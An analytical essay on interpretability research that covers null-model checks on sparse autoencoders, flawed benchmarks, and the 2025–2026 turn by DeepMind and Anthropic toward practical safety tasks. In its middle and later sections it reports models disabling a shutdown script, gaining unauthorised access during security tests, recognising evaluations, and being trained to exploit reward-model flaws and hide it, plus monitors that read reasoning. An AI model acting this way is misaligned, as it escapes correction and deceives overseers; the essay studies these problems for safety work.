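Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with several random versions of it. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals.

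For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation based on the texts that activated the feature most. In a test called fuzzing, the language model then saw texts with some tokens marked and judged from the explanation whether those tokens had activated the feature. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of every token, and the scores fell almost to chance. So an SAE can fail this test, but SAEs on random networks mostly pass it.

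Some of the explanations were fluent but misleading. One feature from a random network was active on the letters "Stark". Its strongest examples mentioned an orchestra from Starkville, Mississippi, a firm called Stark Raving Solutions, and the Marvel hero Tony Stark, but the explanation described the feature as representing people or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. They also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

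H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token i. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four has ln 4, about 1.39. In random networks, features stuck to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, they spread over more tokens in later layers, and some of these broader features still had good explanations. Training had produced something that the average score did not capture.

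Bricken and colleagues included this check in the original SAE work in 2023. They compared their one-layer model with a random one, and the automatic scores differed between the two. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer difference in their smallest models, and it narrowed as the models grew. The scores therefore passed a sanity check on a tiny network but were much less informative on the larger ones that people care about.

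### Random parts and unread explanations

In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the network. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping every feature's direction close to a random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 on how well a language model could use their explanations, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 on detecting concepts, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 on editing one fact about a place without changing others, compared with 0.72.

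The numbers are striking, but "close to random" allows more learning than it seems to. The rule was that each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which means staying within about 37 degrees. Suppose a true feature is at right angles to that starting point. The SAE's direction can then turn to

0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (true feature)

which still obeys the rule and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the true feature. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, like the one here, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. An SAE with this much freedom can learn a great deal.

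SAEs with completely fixed random directions are a better null model, and most of their scores were clearly worse than those of ordinary SAEs. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Concept detection with a single feature barely changed, and at one setting both kinds of SAE scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. The study is therefore very damaging to that one test and only moderately damaging to the others. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs in general.

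Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a cruder flaw in October 2026. The website Neuronpedia stores fuzzing tests for a large number of SAE features. Its positive examples for one GPT-2 SAE are snippets of 17 tokens, nearly always cut so that the strongest activation is in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked never looks at the explanation, yet it scored 0.979 across 500 features. The language models that had read the explanations scored 0.838. (The score averages accuracy on positive and negative examples, so guessing gives 0.5.)

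Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code. If the marks in the negative examples were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880, which is not a clear win. But another rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969. Chen found no sign that the language models had used the shortcut, although only 16 examples per model could have revealed it.

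Chen then removed the positional clue by cutting the snippets at random points. One model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right explanation, and 0.013 when it was given a shuffled one. The shuffled explanations are another null model, and the right ones easily beat it, so SAE explanations evidently contain real information about when a feature is active.

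### How basic science can test itself

Researchers found all these flaws through basic science, using random networks, artificial features and shuffled explanations, without a practical application. This is a strong argument against the claim that only practical tasks keep researchers honest. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences, states the underlying requirement that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. A description of a model deciding to soften bad news may convince a reader, but its being convincing is not evidence that the model made that decision. The evidence has to come from something the explanation can't influence, such as what the model does when researchers change its activations.

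Leo Gao proposes two measures of this kind in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. One tests an explanation of a feature by replacing the feature's real activations with the ones the explanation predicts. Suppose a feature has activations of 2.1, 0, 1.8 and 0.4 on four tokens, and the explanation "active on Arabic script" predicts 2, 0, 2 and 0. This explanation would probably do well in a fuzzing test. But if the network predicts text less accurately after the replacement, the weak activation of 0.4, which the explanation missed, may have affected its predictions. A random network can't score impressively on this test because it predicts text so badly that it has no performance to preserve.

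The other measure tests circuits, small sets of parts that researchers believe produce a particular behaviour. The researchers remove everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the circuit is sufficient. They should also remove the circuit and leave the rest, to see whether it is necessary. A tiny example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates why sufficiency is not enough. Let the input X be 0 or 1, let two parts A and B each copy it, and let the output be 1 if either A or B is 1:

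A = X, B = X, output = A or B

If researchers remove B by setting it to 0, the output still equals X, so A looks like the whole explanation. If they remove A instead, B does. Each circuit passes the sufficiency test perfectly, but neither is right. Each also fails the necessity test, because removing either A or B alone leaves the output unchanged. Only the circuit containing both A and B passes. The researchers could also force A to be 1 when the input is 0. The real output would then be 1, but an explanation based only on B predicts 0.

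Large networks contain a lot of redundancy like this, and when researchers disable a part that seemed important, other parts often compensate. A commenter on Gao's post said that this kind of self-repair had made him less optimistic about ambitious interpretability in practice as well as in theory. Anyone can see which parts to disable together in the toy example, but finding the right combinations in a network with billions of weights is an unsolved problem.

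### Networks built to be readable

Gao's own team has made the most progress on circuits, by training networks that are easier to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each part connects to only a few others. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Each circuit was sufficient for its task and also necessary, since removing its few parts badly damaged performance.

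Gao compares this with a well-known circuit from 2022, which explains how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". That circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between tokens) with 64 channels each, for a total of over 1,500 channels, and it leaves out a large part of the network. The new circuits explain tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Researchers can often fully understand one of these new circuits in a day.

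The new circuits also pass a slightly stricter test. Researchers usually remove a part by fixing it at its average value. An average over the task's own prompts preserves whatever those prompts have in common. For instance, if every prompt breaks off inside a quotation, a part that signals "inside a quotation" keeps sending that signal after its supposed removal. Gao's team avoided this by averaging over the whole range of training text.

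The team trained the readable networks from scratch, so they do not explain the models that people use, and the method can't scale to the largest ones. The team has experimented with "bridges" that translate between a sparse network and an existing one, and Gao guesses that extending the method to existing models is feasible. He also admitted in 2025 that a randomly chosen neuron or connection was far harder to understand than those in the selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), a follow-up, partly addressed this problem by finding that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights make sense one at a time, which is not true of ordinary networks. Researchers doing ambitious work can evidently set themselves a problem, measure it and make progress on it without any application.

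### When every method scores zero

Gao's preferred version of the circuit test is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. Every technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers can't use them to tell which of two methods is better, though Gao takes the zeros as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve. He also sees an awkward incentive, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than the last one. He thinks the field should solve this by valuing rigour more, but that change would be hard to bring about.

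In January 2026, ARC, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo* in response to the debate between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC's researchers think the field is not close to fully understanding these networks, and that ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-1, which had about 117 million parameters, more than 80,000 times as many as the largest network in *AlgZoo*.

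The comparison is a little unfair to Gao, because he would train his GPT-1 to be readable and ARC did not train its networks that way. ARC's standard for full understanding is also very demanding. Still, AlgZoo is a clear example of a test that researchers can fail without any practical task. Nobody needs to monitor a network with 1,408 parameters, but failing to explain one is informative.

### Proxy tasks drift too

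Practical tasks can also mislead. By Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". If 90 of the 100 lies in a benchmark contain such an admission, the detector catches 90% of them. It would catch none of the lies told by a model that doesn't write down its plans, which is the case safety researchers worry about. As a team raises its score by getting better at spotting admissions, the score becomes less informative about deception.

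The team's remedy is to keep asking how a proxy task might differ from the real goal, to test on different data, and to change the task when it stops being useful. This is sensible, but it relies on the researchers' judgement, and the argument for practical tasks began with the worry that researchers fool themselves.

Tasks of this sort have already gone wrong in one case. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests. One test measures performance on a seemingly practical task, removing gender bias from a profession classifier by deleting a few features. When Chanin deleted 500 features at a time, SAEs scored worse the longer they had trained. At a standard setting of 10 features, this still happened to two of the four SAEs. On artificial data with known features, worse SAEs tended to score higher when many features were deleted.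 Another test, which checks whether deleting features harms one classifier and spares related ones, had similar faults.

This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because their good results on the profession test were among the better signs of progress in SAE research. Chanin also trained four close variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. On several tests, a different variant scored best in each round of training, so a comparison based on a single round would have reflected chance.

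The most reliable test in the audit used the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, though even it was poor at distinguishing SAEs of the same design. Chanin attributes its reliability to the large number of datasets (the standard version used five) and to more careful fitting of the classifiers. Both are general ways to improve a measurement and would help an intrinsic test just as much.

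A practical task can also give an interpretability tool credit for results that come from something simpler. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request only if logging is off and the estimated risk is high. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest. Some models had learned to explain their real rule, some to give a false one, and some to give no explanation.

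When the models gave truthful explanations of their own behavior, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that examined their internals. An auditor who tested a tool only on models like these might credit it with discoveries that asking would also have produced. When the explanations were false or missing, methods based on gradients (how much the output changes when an input changes slightly) raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The SAEs may have done worse because they came from a public collection trained on the original models, before fine-tuning introduced the hidden rules.

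Zhong and colleagues also put a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is how much information, in nats, the tool's output adds about the model's decision to what the agent already knows from the examples and the model's explanation. If I is zero, the best possible gain is zero, however impressive the output looks. A gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats. The formula makes the choice of baseline explicit, because I depends on what the agent could have learned without the tool.

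A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that when developers optimise a model against a signal from an interpretability tool, they reward the model for hiding what the tool detects. The commenter thought ambitious methods might resist this better, but nobody has methods good enough to test this.

### Any test that a method can fail

Researchers do need tests they can fail, but the argument about drift does not show that those tests must be practical. Tests with random networks revealed the weakness of automatic explanation scores, and tests with artificial features did the same for reconstruction error. A practical test with a poor baseline can make a method look better than it is, just as a poor intrinsic test can. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours a pragmatic approach but warns that a benchmark of usefulness without a null model can still produce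 false findings.

DeepMind's team accepts much of this. For projects that aim at understanding, the team allows the "proxy task" to be any falsifiable prediction that follows from the explanation. Gao's circuit tests meet that standard. The team and Gao still disagree, mostly about which networks to study. The team thinks toy models and very small language models are so different from today's leading systems that researchers may end up explaining quirks of the small models, so it asks for a stronger justification for studying them. Gao thinks researchers will learn how to explain large networks by first explaining small ones. Evidence of self-deception can't settle this, because researchers can deceive themselves about networks of any size.

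One advantage of practical tasks is that other people usually supply the competing methods. A team that builds a detector of harmful requests has to compare it with linear probes and prompting. A team that designs its own measure of understanding also decides what counts as a fair comparison, and it can easily leave out one that would make its method look bad. Researchers had known since at least 2018 that random networks could serve as a check, and Bricken and colleagues had used them to check SAEs in 2023, yet the check did not become routine. It took losses on practical tasks to make DeepMind's team reconsider. For researchers who know they are bad at criticising their own work, this is a good reason to include some practical tasks.

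Even success on a practical task may be weak evidence that an explanation is true. A probe can detect sentiment in an untrained BERT, so a company could sell the detector without knowing how BERT works. To support a claim that they understand a network, researchers need to predict what it will do after a change nobody has tried, in a case where a random network or a simpler explanation would give a different answer.

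## Why did leading interpretability teams turn to practical tasks in 2025 and 2026?

When Smith and colleagues published the losses of Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025, the team gave SAE research a lower priority but did not give up on reverse-engineering. The team later explained that it had thought SAEs had some use, but not enough to justify the work the field was putting into them. On 1 December 2025, it announced that it no longer aimed for complete reverse-engineering. Anthropic's team, whose 2023 work had made SAEs popular, described a similar shift a year later.

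### Doubts in public

In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a conversation published on 27 March 2025, Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, discussed the waning enthusiasm for SAEs. He also contrasted two philosophies of interpretability, one that seeks scientific understanding and one that seeks solutions to practical problems. Others were still hopeful, including Amodei, who wrote in April of the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers would understand AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

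In May, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published a much harsher view in an article called *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of effort had produced little because the field rested on the wrong assumption that researchers can reduce the behaviour of a very complex system to mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow. They recommended working from the top down, starting with patterns spread over many neurons, much as weather forecasters work with fronts and pressure systems rather than single molecules.

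The benchmark results fit this view rather well, since probes and steering vectors both start from a concept and look for a pattern that corresponds to it. Hendrycks had held the view for a long time. In a comment under the Google DeepMind post, he noted that he had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 list of research directions. He blamed the field's long attachment to the approach partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah. His doubt deserves more credit than hindsight because it was on record in 2021, though leaving a topic off a list is a vague prediction. The argument from complexity is weaker than it seems, because biologists cannot give a complete account of a cell but still know how many of its parts work, and medicine depends on that knowledge.

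Nanda, who compares interpretability to biology, told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of the field, which he had once hoped for, was probably dead. In the interview, recorded in July 2025 and released that September, he said he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, at least not before competition pushes companies to deploy systems as capable as people. He had come to expect a high chance of a medium benefit from interpretability, rather than a low chance of an enormous one.

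Wiblin's summary of the interview suggests that a medium benefit might be detecting, 90% of the time, 90% of the concepts a model is using. That would be a real help, but taken literally it means catching 81% of the concepts, and a plan to deceive could be among the other 19%. Nanda therefore wants to combine several imperfect safeguards. If a second safeguard also missed 19% of cases, and its misses were independent of the first one's, the two together would miss under 4%. Real safeguards would probably miss some of the same cases, so the true figure would be higher.

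One of his reasons for caution was that exciting results had often turned out to have more than one explanation. In a well-known experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions to Rome when asked how to get there. The edit may have replaced the stored fact, or it may have left that fact in place and added a new one strong enough to override it. The edited model also answered Rome when someone said they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, which fits the second explanation. The difference matters for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, because users can recover suppressed knowledge much more easily than deleted knowledge.

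### A distant goal and a task for this month

In December, Google DeepMind's team announced an approach that starts with what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help make the arrival of very capable AI go well. One example is stopping future models from acting differently when they are being tested. The team then picks a proxy task, such as suppressing this behaviour in a model that shows it today. It considers a proxy good if success would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the North Star.

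Next the researchers try the simplest methods, including reading the model's written reasoning, before designing anything new. They took this approach in 2025 when they investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown.

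When the researchers read the model's reasoning, they found that it was trying to finish the maths problems and had trouble reconciling the two instructions, though its behaviour had looked like a drive for self-preservation. They then stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the resistance stopped completely, without the team having to look inside the network. In the Wiblin interview, Nanda called this slightly embarrassing for the fancier techniques.

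Some of the team's projects start from curiosity, without a task. The researchers choose a setting likely to matter later, such as models trained to reason at length, and explore it freely for about two weeks. Every few days they ask what the main idea is. At the end they look for a task that would show whether they have found anything. If they can't find such a task, they may extend the exploration, but the team advises doing this only once.

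One such project compared a reasoning model with the base model it was made from. The two mostly predicted the same next token but differed sharply at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. They made this guess before they thought of a task to test it. In the test, the base model wrote the text while the reasoning model controlled when it backtracked, and this recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

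The team prefers tests that do not depend on interpretability's own vocabulary. For example, an SAE feature's description is weak evidence that the feature represents being tested. The evidence is better if a vector made from prompts about tests changes how often the model attempts blackmail.

Jack Lindsey, who led a team of five at Anthropic, uses tasks differently. As Google DeepMind's researchers describe it, his team picks an interesting question and tries everything on it until they understand it. Lindsey finds tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and he is wary of focusing on one too early. One project he supervised began with a vague question about the nature of the "Assistant", the character that a chat model plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to it. They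 asked only afterward whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to jailbreak.

Under a strict two-week rule, that project might have ended early. Lindsey's best-known result also began when he asked what would happen if he steered a model towards believing that it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed people more often in tests. Nobody would want to choose a steering vector for that effect, since the researcher would then be producing the bad behaviour they meant to measure. The DeepMind team accepts that Lindsey's approach works for him, because he has unusually good judgement about what to pursue and his team is among the first to examine each new Claude model, when there is still plenty to find. It expects few other researchers to have these advantages.

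### What DeepMind's team did not give up

Google DeepMind's team calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and cannot rule out that it would succeed with more time and money. The post does not tell researchers to stop this work, but the team thinks the next researcher to join the field would do more good by working on safety problems in current models. It would welcome a highly complex method, including one from ambitious research, if the method demonstrably did better on an important task. The team says that it is, in a strict sense, giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but that its real goal was always to make advanced AI go well.

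Richard Ngo was not reassured. In the same discussion, he wrote that much of AI safety seemed to have given up on fundamental scientific progress. He thought older researchers at least knew what they had abandoned, while the next generation might abandon it without knowing it had been possible. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected, which led Ngo to clarify what he was criticizing. Shah had also influenced the change of direction, and the team thanks him for having been right about many of its points well before the team was.

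### Anthropic's update

By late 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed course. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically focused on fully understanding networks by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, he wrote, it had moved substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His first reason is that Anthropic now needs interpretability for its safety work.

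Part of this need arises because the simplest tool, reading a model's written reasoning, is weakening. In the 2025 Wiblin interview, Nanda marvelled that models "just think in English", but he warned that this was fragile. The written reasoning was never a perfect record. Asked whether magnesium has a higher atomic number than aluminium, and then the reverse, a model would sometimes say yes both times and give plausible reasoning for each. Nanda asked only whether a model could do something seriously harmful without its written reasoning revealing it.

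Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors that read only text will miss more of it, and researchers will need monitors that read activations. DeepMind's rule of trying the simplest method first worked in 2025, when reading the written reasoning settled the shutdown case, but the rule is much less useful when that method no longer works.

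Anthropic also had real incidents to explain. In July 2026 it reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a third party had set up the test environment wrongly, which gave the models access to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests. Anthropic concluded that its security had failed and that the models had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Such conclusions about a model depend on what it was representing when it acted. Lindsey says that his team has put significant work into investigating this, and cites separate assessments of the recent cybersecurity incidents and of the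 UK institute's case.

Anthropic is still doing some basic research on model cognition and on generalisation, which is how training in one situation affects behaviour in others. Lindsey writes that the company increasingly needs interpretability to anticipate how its training will shape the alignment of its models. A theory of when training carries over to new situations would be basic science that the company could use immediately. The team is also studying cognition at several levels of abstraction, so it no longer assumes that an explanation must start with the smallest parts.

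Work on features continued during the shift. In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether it will steer the model. In June, Anthropic published work on SAEs that average over a whole turn of a conversation. DeepMind's team released Gemma Scope 2, a new public collection of such tools, three weeks after announcing its change of direction.

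### Lost tests or new needs?

The lost tests were decisive in DeepMind's decision on SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the December post, Nanda repeated that improving the reconstruction scores had taught him little, but said that SAEs were still good for coming up with hypotheses. The team doubts it could have reached its decision with any confidence without practical tasks.

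The losses by SAEs don't fully explain why the team dropped the larger aim, since it could have tried another way of taking networks apart. Google DeepMind's researchers give further reasons, mostly about slow progress toward that aim itself. SAEs still left a large error that showed no sign of going away. Networks compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes the experiments harder to interpret. Networks built to be readable looked too expensive to train at full scale. And the behaviour that now matters most involves long chains of reasoning, random choices of words and outside tools, while most existing methods explain how a model produces one token.

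*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, written in September 2026, describes the same disappointment from outside. In its account, teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text or to text with no apparent connection. These are failures of explanation, so they would count against the maps even if nobody wanted to use them to detect lies.

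New needs arose at about the same time. Researchers had predicted for years that models would recognise tests and behave differently in them, but saw little of this before 2025. Then Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it could tell that they were tests. This gave interpretability researchers an urgent problem that better test data could not easily fix. In his talk, Nanda said that the long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been basically useless for this problem, and that subtracting one simple vector had worked.

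Tests still have some value despite this problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is designed to detect. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what we would expect from a model that behaves well only when observed. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. However, OpenAI finds that each generation of models can spot artificial details that the previous generation missed, so the tests need constant repair.

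These causes can't be weighed exactly, but their importance clearly differed between the two companies. DeepMind's team stopped working on one method because it lost in comparison tests, and gave up the larger goal because progress was slow and new opportunities had appeared. The team now thinks the best argument for its approach is that it seems to have an impact. At Anthropic, new needs seem to have mattered more, since the team was still improving SAEs months into the shift. Disappointment probably played some part too. If Lindsey's team had expected to explain Claude fully within two years, the incidents would have been a reason to finish that work. The team instead chose work that should produce results in 6 to 18 months, which implies that it does not expect full understanding so soon.

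### The case for staying

Leo Gao defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published on 5 December 2025, four days after the DeepMind post. He stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's interpretability team. He argues that understanding matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. A model that passes every test may be trustworthy, or it may be scheming and able to recognise the tests. If both kinds of model have a 99% chance of passing each test, even a thousand passes don't change the odds that the model is scheming, but evidence from inside the network could.

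The work on Sonnet 4.5 supports both sides of this argument. Researchers separated the two hypotheses with a single steering vector, long before anyone fully understood the model. But the vector might also have contained concepts related to bad behaviour, in which case it would have caused some of the misconduct it seemed to uncover. DeepMind's researchers raise this possibility and do not believe it happened here, but someone who knew exactly what the vector did would not have to rely on that belief.

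Gao also argues that understanding why a safety method works will help with future models. He compares much practical work to fixing broken software by switching settings on and off until it runs. The fix may hold, but nobody knows what will break it. A researcher who understands the method is more likely to know which changes to a model will defeat it, or at least to get a warning. Gao thinks many practical methods are certain to fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they will last long enough.

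The longest reply to Gao questions what "full" understanding could mean. Perhaps it means that a person could answer any particular question about the network, given enough time, without holding all of it in mind. But to be sure of an answer, that person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which would require examining the whole network in detail. If a well-supported guess is good enough, it is hard to distinguish ambitious from pragmatic work. The critic still likes most of the ambitious projects and thinks many of them are more likely to apply to very different future systems, so in practice the two sides would fund much of the same research.

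They differ more over how to recognise a promising project. Another commenter under Gao's post proposed calling a project promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI. By that standard, a project can look very limited today and still deserve support. A 2026 critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, adds that practical scores select for the wrong work. It argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a network's internals, and others then judge them against methods that skip it. Projects therefore survive if they beat the baseline, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding.

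This is a fair objection to ranking every project by its benchmark score. It has less force against DeepMind's actual rule, which also accepts a surprising prediction about a network as a task and doesn't require it to beat a baseline. People may still apply the rule in a way that favors benchmarks, because a team under pressure to explain a recent incident will find it easier to defend a better detector than a correct prediction about an obscure part of a network.

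### Is a change of priorities evidence?

A team can change course without becoming more pessimistic about its old aim. Suppose full understanding would be worth 100 units and has a 10% chance of arriving in time, so working on it is worth 10. In 2024, when models did little that needed investigating, practical work might have been worth 8, so the team would have kept the ambitious aim. In 2026, with real incidents and models that recognise tests, practical work is worth 15, so the team switches even though its 10% estimate hasn't changed. The team would also have switched if practical work had stayed at 8 and the chance of success had fallen to 5%, and its announcement might have looked much the same.

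To weigh a change of course in the same way as a lost test, suppose for illustration that a team would have a 90% chance of changing course if its approach were a dead end, and a 70% chance if the approach were merely immature but urgent problems had come up elsewhere. The change then multiplies the odds of a dead end by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, which raises a 50% probability to 56%. The increase should be smaller for anyone who has already counted the benchmark losses, because DeepMind's team changed course partly in response to them. For that reader, the decision is new evidence only to the extent that it reflects what the researchers knew but had not published, such as failed projects.

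The two teams also did not decide independently. DeepMind's leading example of good practical work was Lindsey's steering of Sonnet 4.5, and Lindsey commented on a draft of the DeepMind post. Both teams work inside companies that build the most capable models, so they see new problems first and can act on what they find. This makes practical work more useful to them than to a university group with a small model and no incidents to explain. DeepMind's team believes its advice applies outside such companies too, and denies that it needed to prove its usefulness to Google.

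The shift to practical tasks is therefore weak evidence that full understanding is impossible, and somewhat better evidence that the people closest to the work do not expect to reach it within a few years. Nanda called the most ambitious vision probably dead mainly because he thought it could not succeed in time. The shift is hardly evidence against studying networks from the inside, since Anthropic turned to practical problems largely because it expects to learn less from what its models write.

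## Which practical successes followed, and which kind of research earned them?

Researchers who look inside networks had several practical successes in 2025 and 2026. They helped to audit new models, traced a strange fault to its source in the training data, and put detectors into a commercial product. Defenders of basic research can present these as the payoff that critics had asked for, but only if the successes depended on basic research. A fair measure of what a method contributed is

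credit = result with the method − result with the best alternative

If auditors find a model's hidden goal in 15 of 100 attempts with a new tool, and in 12 of 100 by searching its training data, the tool gets credit for 3 successes, not 15. Researchers often didn't try the best alternative, so anyone assigning credit has to estimate how well it would have done.

### Tests that the model recognised

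Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave it 100 invented situations in which it could misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model misbehaved in none of them. But more than 80% of the time, it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

The researchers then used steering to weaken the model's recognition of tests. Some of their vectors were SAE features, including one for fake or suspicious content. Four others came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." Subtracting this pair's vector pushed the model towards treating the situation as real.

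Every vector made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the situations, though most gave between 0 and 5%. The 8–9% figure is the highest of many, and the researchers had adjusted the steering strength by hand to get large effects, so it isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones caused no misbehaviour, so a strong push in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the result. This check is less informative about the vectors from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not match strengths in that comparison.

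The effect also varied with the test. On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to only one or a few cases. On a test about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the original situations and over 40% of the sabotage ones. The new model therefore seemed better behaved, but its perfect score had overstated the difference.

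SAEs did not beat the simple vectors at this job. In an experiment with longer conversations, one SAE vector, the feature for suspicious content, and one simple vector, the fictional-or-real pair, stood out. SAEs did provide evidence that the model had learned to recognise tests. Hua, an AI safety researcher, points out in a summary that features related to evaluations had become more active during the later stages of training. But the model also wrote about tests in most of its answers, so people could have suspected this without an SAE.

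Most of the credit goes to steering vectors, which are older and simpler than SAEs. They depend on the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, but researchers were already adding and subtracting word vectors in 2013, ten years before SAEs became popular. Writing more realistic tests is the obvious alternative that doesn't use the network's internals. Anthropic also called for such tests but did not compare them with steering, so it is hard to say how much using the internals added.

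### The auditing game

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a more controlled test in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a made-up study, which listed 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know how the model had been trained then tried to identify its objective.

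The main objection is that success at this task in earlier work "crucially relied on training data access", according to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The SAE in the original game was trained on the invented documents. In a later version with AI agents as auditors, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on those documents but failed with one trained on other text. The SAE may therefore have worked as a search engine for incriminating text.

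An ordinary search engine worked very well when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let some agents search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the documents. These agents searched for terms like "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and interpretability tools gave them no further advantage. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the cause to lie in the later stages and looked mostly there.

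Asking the model in an unusual way worked too. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, cite a trick from the original game in which the model continues a text that describes "the assistant" in the third person. It revealed information about the flaws in 11.4% of samples. If the samples are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 20 is

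1 − 0.886²⁰ ≈ 0.91

An auditor would still have to recognise the leak among 19 or so harmless answers.

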